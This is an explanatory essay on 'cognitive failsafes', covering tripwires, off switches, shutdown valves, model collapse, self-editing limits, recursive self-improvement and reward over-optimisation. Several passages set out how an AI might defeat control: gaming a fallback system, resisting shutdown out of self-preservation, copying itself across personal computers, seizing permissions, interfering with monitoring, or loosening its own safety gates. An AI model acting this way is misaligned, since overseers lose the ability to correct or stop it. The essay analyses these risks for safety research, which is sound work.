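# Cognitive failsafes: whether an intelligent system can stop itself before a point of no return

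## What is a cognitive failsafe, and what is it meant to prevent?

A cognitive failsafe is a mechanism inside an intelligent system that detects when an irreversible failure is approaching and moves the system to a safe state while recovery is still possible. The system might be a language model, a robot's controller or a program that rewrites parts of itself. The term has no settled technical meaning, but it combines two established ideas. Engineers have long fitted automatic protection to boilers, chemical plants and household wiring, and they know a good deal about how it fails. Writers on advanced AI have proposed similar devices, called tripwires, at first only in theory.

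The worry behind failsafes is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too quickly and irreversibly for anyone to gather the facts and intervene. He argued that the people who start such a machine should be certain that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. A failsafe is a safeguard in case they gave it the wrong purpose, or the machine malfunctions while pursuing a suitable one.

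### The four parts

A failsafe has a sensor that measures something about the system, a rule for when to act, an action, and a safe state that the action puts the system in. The first three come from the process industries. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes protective equipment as sensors, logic solvers and final elements (the valves or switches that do the physical work), which together take an industrial process to a safe state when it violates specified conditions. Engineers usually know what the safe state is for a chemical plant, but somebody has to invent one for a learning system, so the definition here includes it as a fourth part.

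A household fuse has all four parts of a failsafe. It is a short piece of wire that heats up as current passes through it. Above a certain current the wire melts, which opens the circuit and cuts power to the appliance. The wire's temperature is the sensor, its melting point is the decision rule, and the gap it leaves is the action. The safe state is a circuit without current. An ammeter would detect the same overload but wouldn't stop it. Replacing the fuse with a nail, an old and dangerous household repair, makes the threshold (the signal value at which the device acts) too high, so the wiring in the walls burns first. A working fuse on the wrong circuit can also do harm, because cutting the power is safe for a kettle but unsafe for the pump that cools a reactor.

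A failsafe can trigger correctly and still leave a system in danger. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens when pressure passes a set level and should close again when the pressure has fallen. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, a failure in the feedwater pumps led the reactor to shut down automatically. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the valve then stuck open while the control-room instruments showed it closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The staff, unaware of this, cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core partly melted. Both automatic protections had triggered correctly, but neither left the plant in a safe state, because a reactor that has shut down still produces heat from radioactive decay and still needs water over its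 core.

The staff also had no instrument for the water level over the core. They inferred it from the level in another vessel, which stayed high while the core ran dry. HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, advises plant designers to measure the dangerous quantity as directly as they can. In its example, the blades drop off a stirrer in a chemical reactor, and the speed of the shaft still looks normal but the torque on it does not. Much of what can be measured easily in an AI system is more like the shaft speed, in that it can look normal after something has gone wrong.

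Other lessons from HSE also apply here. A trip, its word for an automatic protective shutdown, should not reset itself without good justification. Designers should leave a margin between the trip setting and the limit of safe operation. The part that acts should move to the tripped position when it loses power or signal, so that a failsafe that stops working shuts down the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. HSE also reports that the acting part is often the least reliable in the chain, yet most discussion of cognitive failsafes concerns detection. These rules come from long experience with pipes, valves and relays, not with machines that learn. HSE's guidance treats a learning system in direct control of a process as a novelty that needs its own risk assessment.

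The simplest candidate for an AI system's safe state is a halt. Others are a saved earlier version of the system and a simpler controller that people already trust. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the last option. When a monitor confidently detects seriously harmful behaviour, the operators shut the system down and hand its work to a more trusted one. The same paper raises the possibility that a powerful AI agent could predict what the fallback system will do and set things up so that the "safe" response also achieves the agent's goal.

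### Tripwires, inspections and off switches

In AI, the idea goes back mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists tripwires among the ways to limit what a very capable system can do. A tripwire automatically detects and reacts to an actual or attempted breach of containment. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, describes three kinds, which monitor the AI's behaviour, its abilities and the content of its internal processing. Bostrom thought tripwires were useful mainly during development and alongside other methods. He expected that an advanced AI might get around them in an unforeseen way, and that developers might lose patience with them if their work kept being stopped.

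Later writers kept the core of the idea. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, define tripwires as systems that monitor a running AI and shut it down if they detect an anomaly that suggests malfunction or danger. The *Tripwire* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much early AI-safety discussion took place, defines them more narrowly as mechanisms that look for signs of misalignment, meaning that the AI has goals other than those its designers wanted. A cognitive failsafe has to cover more than misalignment, because a system can ruin itself even if its goals remain intact.

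Bostrom's tripwires are also mostly external to the AI. Detectors surround its container, and project staff test the system at intervals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary, describes these tests as happening without the system's knowledge. Only the type of tripwire that monitors internal processing is a close precursor of the cognitive failsafe. It runs whenever the system runs, measures quantities that may never appear in the system's output, and triggers a fixed response without a person having to decide.

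People in AI policy also use the word "tripwire" for an outside inspection, which works differently. Carnegie Endowment (2024) discusses tripwires for if-then commitments, which are promises by a developer to take a precaution if a model reaches a stated level of ability. It pairs them with "limit evals", the hardest tests of an ability that anyone could in principle run. One such test would check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. This is a strong test of the dangerous ability, but by the same account it is difficult and costly. Nobody will run it every few minutes, so it can't protect against a failure that begins and ends between two inspections.

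An off switch cannot detect danger, so a person must notice the danger, judge it and press the button. People are unreliable at this even in well-run plants. HSE typically assumes that an operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and it allows one in a hundred only where the alarms and training are exceptionally good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that switching a machine off is often practical and effective, but notes that relying on this assumes that somebody identifies the dangerous activity in time, that the activity is confined to components people can reach, and that stopping it creates no greater hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists off switches among the conventional methods and calls for new techniques for very powerful systems that may work against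 attempts to control them.

So the case for putting the mechanism inside is speed and access. The case against is that whatever damages the system may damage its failsafe as well. Process engineers meet this by keeping protective equipment separate from the ordinary controls, so that one fault cannot disable both. Babcock and colleagues want something similar for AI: security boundaries within the containment system, so that the AI can neither switch off its tripwires nor learn how they work. "Inside" is therefore best understood as inside the running system as a whole, and not necessarily inside the part that does the reasoning. (Whether a capable system would tolerate the mechanism at all is a further problem.)

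### Three different points of no return

A point of no return is a state from which no available action can restore the system to acceptable operation. People use the phrase for at least three kinds of AI failure that have little in common, so we need some terms to distinguish them.

Most current AI systems are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training repeatedly adjusts those values so that the program's results score better on some measure. When the system learns by trying actions and receiving a score for each, that score is called the reward. Searching for whatever scores highest is called optimisation. The measure is nearly always a proxy objective, a measurable target that the system optimises in place of what its designers want. For example, designers may want a tutoring program to teach algebra, but they cannot observe understanding directly,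 so they reward the program for the number of exercises that pupils complete.

The system may degrade its own working. The clearest example is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own outputs lose diversity and accuracy. One way to track this is through entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. A model that picks evenly among four answers has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one answer 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, its entropy is about 0.24 bits, and if it always gives the same answer, its entropy is zero. *The Structural Singularity of Self-Optimizing AI*, a forum post, makes the bolder claim that a system which keeps predicting and modifying itself will at some stage overload its own capacity to stay stable, and may fail silently. The post offers this as a conceptual hypothesis and reports no test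 of it. *Entropy Collapse Empirical Detection and Recovery Limits in AI Systems*, a preprint by an independent author, Cody, describes a related pattern in systems that feed on their own results, in which behaviour narrows, a few patterns dominate, and corrective interventions lose their effect. The preprint is also weak support, though the pattern it describes can at least be measured.

Over-optimisation can occur in a system that has no faults. At first the tutoring program raises its score by encouraging pupils to practise, and they learn more algebra. Later it raises the score by setting trivial exercises, which pupils finish in greater numbers but learn less from. This can't be detected from the score alone, and entropy may not reveal it either. It can be detected from a gap between the proxy and an independent measure of the outcome, such as an examination that the program had no part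 in setting. Whether the failure is irreversible depends mostly on its effects outside the machine. The developers can restore last month's version if they kept it, but the pupils may already have lost a year of schooling.

The remaining failure is a loss of outside control, which can happen even when the system is healthy and effective. Babcock and colleagues use "corrigibility" for the aim of designing an AI that helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. The point of no return comes when the makers can no longer find and fix those faults, because the system obstructs them or has moved out of their reach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI confined to data centres as relatively straightforward. Stopping one that has spread across personal computers is much harder. The possible measures include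 cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and it is unclear whether any of them would work. Plausible signs that control is being lost are attempts to copy the system elsewhere, gain new permissions or interfere with monitoring.

The word "available" in the definition matters because a collapse that seems final may lose only a week of work if a saved copy of the model can be restored. Restoring that copy does nothing about a second copy running on someone else's machine. A failsafe that restores an earlier version is therefore a reasonable response to self-degradation or over-optimisation, but close to useless against an escape. One failure can also lead to another, as in Cody's description of a narrowing system that stops responding to correction. Still, a single sensor with a single threshold is unlikely to work for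 all of them, and a claim that "the failsafe works" means little until someone specifies which failure it is for.

### The condition for success

An early-warning signal is a measurable quantity that changes before the failure it predicts. Lead time is the interval between the first reliable signal and the point of no return. If the signal becomes reliable at time $t_s$ and the point of no return falls at $t_n$, the lead time is

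$$L = t_n - t_s.$$

Let $r$ be the time the mechanism takes to recognise the signal and $a$ the time it takes to act and bring the system to the safe state. The failsafe succeeds only if

$$r + a < L.$$

The signal must appear, the mechanism must recognise it, and the action must finish, all before $t_n$. A system that fails without warning has no lead time, so a faster failsafe would not help it.

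Process engineers make a similar calculation. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine for oil refiners, defines the response time available to a safety function as the interval between the moment a process reaches its trip setting and the moment it would reach failure conditions if the function did nothing. The trip setting is a threshold that the process reaches after the first reliable signal, so a high threshold leaves the mechanism less time to act. Suppose a signal becomes reliable 60 minutes before the point of no return and takes 40 minutes to reach the threshold, leaving 20 minutes. If the monitor takes a reading every 15 minutes and restoring a saved version takes 10, the rescue could take up to 25 minutes and come too late. With a reading every 5 minutes, it would take at most 15 minutes, which is soon enough.

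Lowering the threshold would also have given more time, but it would have caused more false alarms, which are trips when no failure was coming. False alarms cause interruptions, and Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may also ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give them, "to disastrous effect". Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, sees a similar danger after a genuine trip. If the operators restart the system in a form that makes shutdown harder, without first studying what happened, the original failsafe was pointless. HSE's rule against self-resetting trips cannot prevent this, because it applies to the equipment and not to the people who reset it.

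Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on cooperative AI, also explains why the inequality may be harder to satisfy for an AI than for a boiler. He defines a shutdown safety valve as a mechanism that automatically shuts a system down under some condition. High-pressure steam does not act to keep the valve closed, but an AI with reason to preserve itself might. If the valve is set to trigger when such an AI becomes dangerously capable, the AI may already be able to prevent the shutdown by then. In that case, $t_n$ comes before $t_s$ and the lead time is negative. This is a theoretical argument about AIs of this kind, not a measurement of an existing system.

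The following sections examine each part of this condition: whether there are limits that a signal could precede, which signals appear and how early, whether a system can recognise them in itself, whether it would let the failsafe act, and where to set a threshold when nobody knows the limit.

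## Is there a limit past which optimisation undermines the optimiser?

A failsafe is useful only if there is a limit it must act before. Several authors have proposed such a limit for systems that keep optimising themselves or learning from their own output. The proposals range from untested forum posts to theorems supported by experiments. Depending on the proposal, a system that reaches the limit may damage itself, stop improving, or begin to improve faster than anyone can follow. Only the first outcome would mean that optimisation undermines the optimiser.

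### Two hypotheses without a test

*The Structural Singularity of Self-Optimizing AI* describes a five-stage path that ends in overload. The trouble begins when the system's predictions start to include its own architecture.

The hypothesis draws on a real difficulty. A program that tries to predict itself exactly must also predict its own prediction, then the prediction of that, without end. But a self-prediction can be useful without being exact. A program can estimate how long its next job will take from a record of earlier jobs, which needs only a small, fixed amount of computation and avoids the regress. The post's remedies include a bound on recursion, so the hypothesis applies at most to systems that lack one. Even for those, it includes no units for load or capacity, so nobody could tell whether a given system was near the limit.

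Dynamic Complexity Theory, another forum proposal, comes with an equation. It represents a system's information state at step $k$ by a vector $Z_k$ and updates it by

$$Z_{k+1} = \alpha\,(Z_k \odot Z_k) + C - \beta Z_k,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors element by element and $C$ is input from the environment. The coefficient $\alpha$ stands for amplification, meaning how efficiently the system turns resources into useful information. Dissipation, $\beta$, covers decay and the cost of upkeep. According to the theory, a system lasts only while $\alpha \geq \beta$. Its author infers that extreme optimisers are impossible, such as the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Dissipation would overtake amplification before such a system became dangerous. If that were right, nature would supply the failsafe.

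The author acknowledges that measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a real AI is an unsolved problem. The condition also has a more basic flaw, because it compares quantities with different units. In the theory, $\alpha$ is information gained per unit of energy and $\beta$ is entropy produced per unit of time. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 bits per joule and $\beta$ is 2 bits per second. The condition seems to hold, since 5 is more than 2. But the same rate of entropy production is 7,200 bits per hour, which makes the condition seem to fail although nothing about the system has changed.

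Treating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as plain numbers doesn't help, because the condition doesn't follow from the equation. Take the simplest case, with one component, constant coefficients and no outside input. If $z$ is the current value and $z'$ the next, then

$$z' = \alpha z^2 - \beta z.$$

A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged. This update has one at zero and another at $z^* = (1+\beta)/\alpha$. The slope of the update at a fixed point is the factor by which each step multiplies a small displacement from it. The slope is $2\alpha z - \beta$, which equals $2 + \beta$ at $z^*$. Since the dissipation $\beta$ is not negative, each step at least doubles a small displacement, so $z^*$ is always unstable and separates two outcomes. In the runs below, $z$ goes towards zero if it starts just below $z^*$ and grows without limit if it starts just above.

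| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Watershed | Start | Next five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.19, 1.95, 1.51, 0.84, 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.63, 2.92, 3.68, 6.04, 17.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.8, 11.1, 19.0, 63.0, 763 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the theory predicts survival from either start, but the run from 2.3 decays to zero. With the two values swapped, it predicts decay, but the run from 8 grows without bound. The predictions fail because $\alpha$ only sets the scale of $z$. Substituting $w = \alpha z$ turns the update into $w' = w^2 - \beta w$, which does not contain $\alpha$.

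Adding a steady input $C$ weakens the theory further. The system can then have a stable resting level above zero, but that level disappears once $4\alpha C$ exceeds $(1+\beta)^2$, and the state grows without limit from any starting point. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this happens when $C$ passes 0.72. Raising amplification can therefore destroy the resting level, and raising dissipation can restore it, which is nearly the reverse of the proposed rule. The full theory lets both coefficients vary with the state, and some choice of functions might well produce a burnout. But the burnout would then result from that choice, and the theory offers no measured functions to justify it.

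The theory also draws on physics, particularly Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This limit is real, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses it, along with limits on power, memory and bandwidth, to derive ceilings on how fast an AI could improve. But a ceiling stops growth without damaging the AI. A data centre that can draw no more power still runs the AI it already has, and the energy needed to erase a bit doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

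### Model collapse

Model collapse has much better support, and a bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat, always discarding the old numbers. The standard fit measures variance, the average squared distance from the mean, around the mean of the sample. The sample's points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. With $n$ numbers per generation, the expected variance after $t$ generations is

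$$E[v_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t v_0.$$

For $n = 100$ the loss is 1 per cent a generation. After 100 generations the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$ of the original, or about 37 per cent. A few runs that keep much more variance by chance raise this average, and a typical run ends nearer 13 per cent.

Meanwhile, the centre of the curve drifts, and after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true centre. The variance in the centre's position exactly equals the 63 per cent of the original variance that the curve has lost, so the lost diversity has become error in the centre's position. Each generation still fits its own sample as well as the standard method allows, so checking how well the model fits its training data would not reveal the problem.

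Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention in 2023 with experiments on mixtures of Gaussians, image models and language models. Each generation learned from samples of the one before, and the total number of samples stayed constant. Rare events disappeared first. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that they found "irreversible defects" in the models. Training a model on its own samples cannot restore the information it has lost about the original data, but developers who still have that data can start again.

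*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that model collapse may affect languages with little training data earlier and more severely than widely used ones. A monitor that tracked only average quality could miss this.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) was the main reply. The team pointed out that most earlier studies had replaced old data with new output at every generation, whereas data on the internet mostly accumulate. To compare the two, they trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million adjustable values, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to them. The models' errors on held-out stories rose with each generation when new data replaced old. When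 data accumulated, errors stayed level or fell for every model size and setting tested.

An obvious objection is that accumulation simply gives later models more data. The team checked this by replacing the old stories with an ever larger set of purely synthetic ones. The models still got worse, only more slowly. It therefore matters that the original stories stay in the mix. (These "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "original" is the better word for them.)

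They also proved the contrast for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to data. Let $E_1$ be the expected error of the first model, which learns from original data only. After $n$ generations,

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \leq \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.645\,E_1.$$

Each generation adds its full share of new noise under replacement. Under accumulation, the $i$th batch is only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these additions is finite. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times $E_1$ with replacement and about 1.63 times $E_1$ with accumulation. In the control case, where a growing synthetic set replaces all earlier data, it is about 5.2 times $E_1$ and still rising.

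Accumulating data did not always prevent quality from declining. In a test on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, largely because it defines collapse differently. It proves, for a simplified class of models, that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without bound over the generations, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on real data alone. A model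 can remain worse than one trained on real data without getting worse each generation. A failsafe is needed most when error grows without bound, since developers may choose to accept a fixed increase.

### How much outside data is enough

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, tries to state the condition for collapse in general terms. Let $s_t$ be the share of training signal at generation $t$ that comes from outside the model. Zenil argues that if $s_t$ falls towards zero, the model loses diversity and its average drifts. The drift follows from a short equation. If $\mu_t$ is the model's mean and $\mu$ the true one, then

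$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + s_t(\mu - \mu_t) + \text{noise}.$$

Outside data pull the mean back towards the truth, while noise from finite samples and imperfect training moves it around. If the share of outside data stays at 10 per cent, the variance of the mean settles at about 5 times the noise variance of one generation, and at 1 per cent it settles at about 50 times. With no outside data, the variance grows indefinitely. The harm therefore increases gradually as the share falls, with no sudden jump at a particular percentage.

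Zenil calls the result conditional, and the condition is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis*, might suggest. Outside signal includes human writing, feedback from an environment, simulation results and an independent checker's verdicts. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, had the rules of the game as a perfect judge. Zenil replies that no perfect judge exists for open-ended language and reasoning, and that using an imperfect one encourages the model to exploit its flaws. That worry is fair, but it is more about over-optimising a proxy than about losing outside signal.

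The step from this theorem to the impossibility of runaway self-improvement is weaker still. Zenil assumes that a system which needs less and less human help also receives less and less outside signal. But an AI that designs and runs its own laboratory experiments could do without people and still learn from the results, which count as outside signal by Zenil's own definition.

If developers keep the old data, a model also need not collapse as the share of outside data approaches zero. In the regression result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, nobody adds outside data after the start, so its share falls to 1 per cent by generation 100 and keeps falling, yet the error stays bounded. Zenil treats their remedy as keeping that share above a fixed minimum, but it doesn't. In his equations, each generation's synthetic data comes only from the latest model, and data from earlier generations doesn't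 accumulate.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, find the exact boundary for bell curves with accumulating data. Let $s_t$ be the real share of the batch added at generation $t$, and $w_t$ the fraction of the whole archive that this batch makes up. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} s_t\,w_t = \infty.$$

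Each term is the amount of fresh real information relative to everything already in the archive. With batches of equal size, $w_t$ falls roughly as $1/t$. A constant real share of 1 per cent is then enough, because the sum of $0.01/t$ grows without limit. A share that shrinks as slowly as $1/\ln t$ is also enough. A share that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ is too small, because the sum stays finite and some error remains permanently.

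Even then, the remaining error is modest. Turgeman and Tirer prove that with 100 real points at the start, the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of the true value, however much synthetic data follows. In the replacement example above, it fell to 37 per cent after 100 generations. They also warn that convergence can be very slow. When more than half of each new batch is synthetic, the mean approaches the truth more slowly than it would with real data, and it slows further as the synthetic share rises. The theorem covers only bell curves, although their experiments with an image generator are consistent with it.

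A failsafe against model collapse could therefore begin with the training records. Before any symptom appears in the model, developers can know whether they have kept the original data and how much new data comes from outside. In terms of the earlier inequality, this could give a long lead time. The check is weakest for data from the web because, as Turgeman and Tirer note, reliably recognising machine-made content is still an unsolved problem.

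### Self-modification and the ability to learn

A theorem about systems that rewrite themselves comes closer to what the Structural Singularity was meant to describe. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that can change the set of rules it can learn. They ask when its edits preserve the standard guarantee that some finite number of examples brings the agent close to the best rule in the set, whatever process generates the examples.

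The answer depends on capacity, measured here by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 1 can produce any labelling of two points, and those of degree 9 can produce any labelling of ten. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has, it may reach degree 9 with only ten data points. It can then fit even noise perfectly, so a perfect score is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh point correctly.

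Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if the combined capacity of everything the agent's editing policy can reach stays below a finite bound. They also propose accepting an edit only if it reduces error on separate validation data by more than a set margin and keeps the agent within a family of rules whose capacity is capped in advance. With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 30 per cent, the best achievable is 10 per cent and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten edits.

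*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, argues that this boundary matters for safety because corrections from people are also examples to learn from. An agent that has edited itself past the boundary might no longer be able to generalise from a finite number of corrections. Crossing it would then be a point of no return, because more feedback wouldn't help.

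The theorem is weaker evidence for such a disaster than it may sound, because it concerns a worst-case guarantee, and an agent can lose that guarantee and still perform well. Large neural networks routinely do well on new examples even though classical capacity bounds guarantee very little about their performance. The proof that self-editing destroys learnability also assumes that the agent values extra capacity for its own sake. Without that assumption, an agent with no cap may cross the boundary but need not.

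The safeguard works only if the agent can't alter the gates, or if every change to them preserves the cap. Wang and colleagues say that an agent may gain by loosening its own gates, so the safeguard itself needs protection, and they do not claim to have solved this.

### When improvement feeds on itself

The opposite possibility is that self-improvement gathers pace. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research as a loop in which better AI makes research more productive and the research yields better AI. People may still do much of the work. Capability $x$ grows according to

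$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b\,f(x(t))\,e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}.$$

Here $b$ is the baseline pace, which depends on money, staff and computing power. The function $f$ falls as capability rises, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. $\Phi$ represents the help that AI gives to research, which arrives after a delay $\tau$ because developers must build, test and deploy an improved system before researchers can use it.

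Now suppose a lucky discovery raises capability slightly. Further progress becomes harder, at a rate $\sigma$. After the delay, research also becomes more productive, at a rate $\chi a$, where $a$ is the gain available in principle and $\chi$ is the fraction that survives testing and deployment. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is the ratio of the two:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

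This number works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, with a threshold of 1. At 0.75, an improvement leads to 0.75 times as much improvement in the next round and 0.56 times as much in the one after, so the effect dies away. At 1.5, it leads to 1.5 times as much and then 2.25 times as much, so the effect grows. With $a = 6$ and $\sigma = 2$, the number is 1.5 if half of the potential gains survive testing and deployment, and 0.75 if only a quarter do. A bottleneck in testing can therefore keep the loop below the threshold without any change in the AI itself.

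The baseline pace $b$ doesn't appear in the ratio, because doubling the research effort speeds up both the benefits of an improvement and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. A laboratory can therefore make very fast progress below the threshold just by spending more. A system above the threshold can also improve slowly, because the growth rate of a small improvement can never exceed $\ln \mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}/\tau$. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a delay of six months, that limit is about 19 per cent a year, so the improvement's effect takes at least 3.6 years to double, however much effort the laboratory adds. Fast growth is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be above the threshold. A failsafe that tripped on rapid gains in test scores would give a false alarm when a company bought more computers, and could miss a slow but self-sustaining loop.

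Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about delay through a different argument. Capability can grow towards infinity by a finite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs, experiments and chip deliveries all take time, which makes such growth harder to achieve than many economic models imply.

Burtsev's simulations use two arbitrary marks on the capability scale, one for broadly human-level AI and a higher one for superhuman AI. Without feedback, the simulated system reaches the higher mark after 96 years. With weak feedback that stays far below the threshold, it takes 74 years. With very strong feedback, which crosses the threshold, it takes about 5 years and moves from the lower mark to the higher in under six months. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the model, and says that existing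 data are not enough to determine $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$ precisely.

Crossing the threshold doesn't damage the system. In the basic model, the runaway phase ends by itself, because $\sigma$ rises as discoveries run out and the reproduction number falls back below 1. But crossing the threshold endangers outside control, since tests and inspections timed for the earlier pace may come too late.

A sensor inside one system might not detect that the threshold has been crossed. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances through publications and shared tools. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1.

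### How firm each limit is

Researchers have found no general limit past which optimisation undermines the optimiser. The only demonstrated self-damage occurs in one particular training procedure, and developers can prevent it by keeping their original data. The other proposed limits either hold under stated assumptions or remain conjecture.

| Proposed limit | Standing | What a failsafe could monitor |
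|---|---|---|
| Model collapse when a model's output replaces its data | Demonstrated in small models, proved for simple ones | Retention of original data; error on real data held back from training |
| Collapse as outside signal fades | Conditional on discarding older data | Share of training signal from outside |
| Loss of the ability to learn through self-editing | Conditional; a theorem about worst-case guarantees | Capacity that the editing rules allow |
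| Recursive criticality | Conditional on the model; key quantities unmeasured | Research gain from one development cycle to the next |
| Structural Singularity | Conjecture | Nothing yet, for want of a measure of load |
| Dynamic Complexity Theory | Conjecture; its condition doesn't follow from its equation | Nothing usable |

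## When does pursuing an imperfect objective start to do harm?

Over-optimisation, as in the tutoring program that turned to trivial exercises, is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

As a system optimises its proxy, the true value rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. A failsafe should act at the peak, but this is difficult because developers can watch the proxy all the time and seldom see the true value.

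A simple example produces the whole curve. Suppose a program writes $n$ answers to a question and a grader picks the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-$n$ sampling. The answers' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader's score equals the true quality, except that one answer in a thousand gets a score of 100 regardless of quality.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
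|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 64.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

With up to about a hundred answers, having more to choose from usually leads to a better pick. Beyond that, the pick is increasingly likely to be one of the rare answers that the grader overrates by mistake. Among 10,000 answers there is almost certainly at least one such mistake, so the pick is no better than an answer chosen at random. True quality peaks somewhere between 100 and 200 answers, but the average score keeps rising as the number of answers grows.

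### Measuring the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and much later work builds on their results. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model is the proxy. Checking it against real people throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements, so the team used another model in their place. The scores from this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion adjustable values, defined what counted as truly good. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion values, on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

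They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the optimised model $\pi$ had moved from the initial model $\pi_0$. Their yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer $y$ has become and averages it over the answers that the optimised model gives. If a model used to choose evenly between two answers and now always gives the same one, that answer has become twice as likely. The divergence is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). For best-of-$n$ sampling the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers comes to 5.9 nats. The distance $d$ is the square root of the divergence, which in this case is 2.4.

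If the initial model's gold score counts as zero, two simple formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which the model itself changes in response to its scores. In both formulas, $\alpha$ reflects how fast the true value improves early on and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the improvement wears off, but each method has its own values for them. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then found that it still held at 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, and the team say it probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

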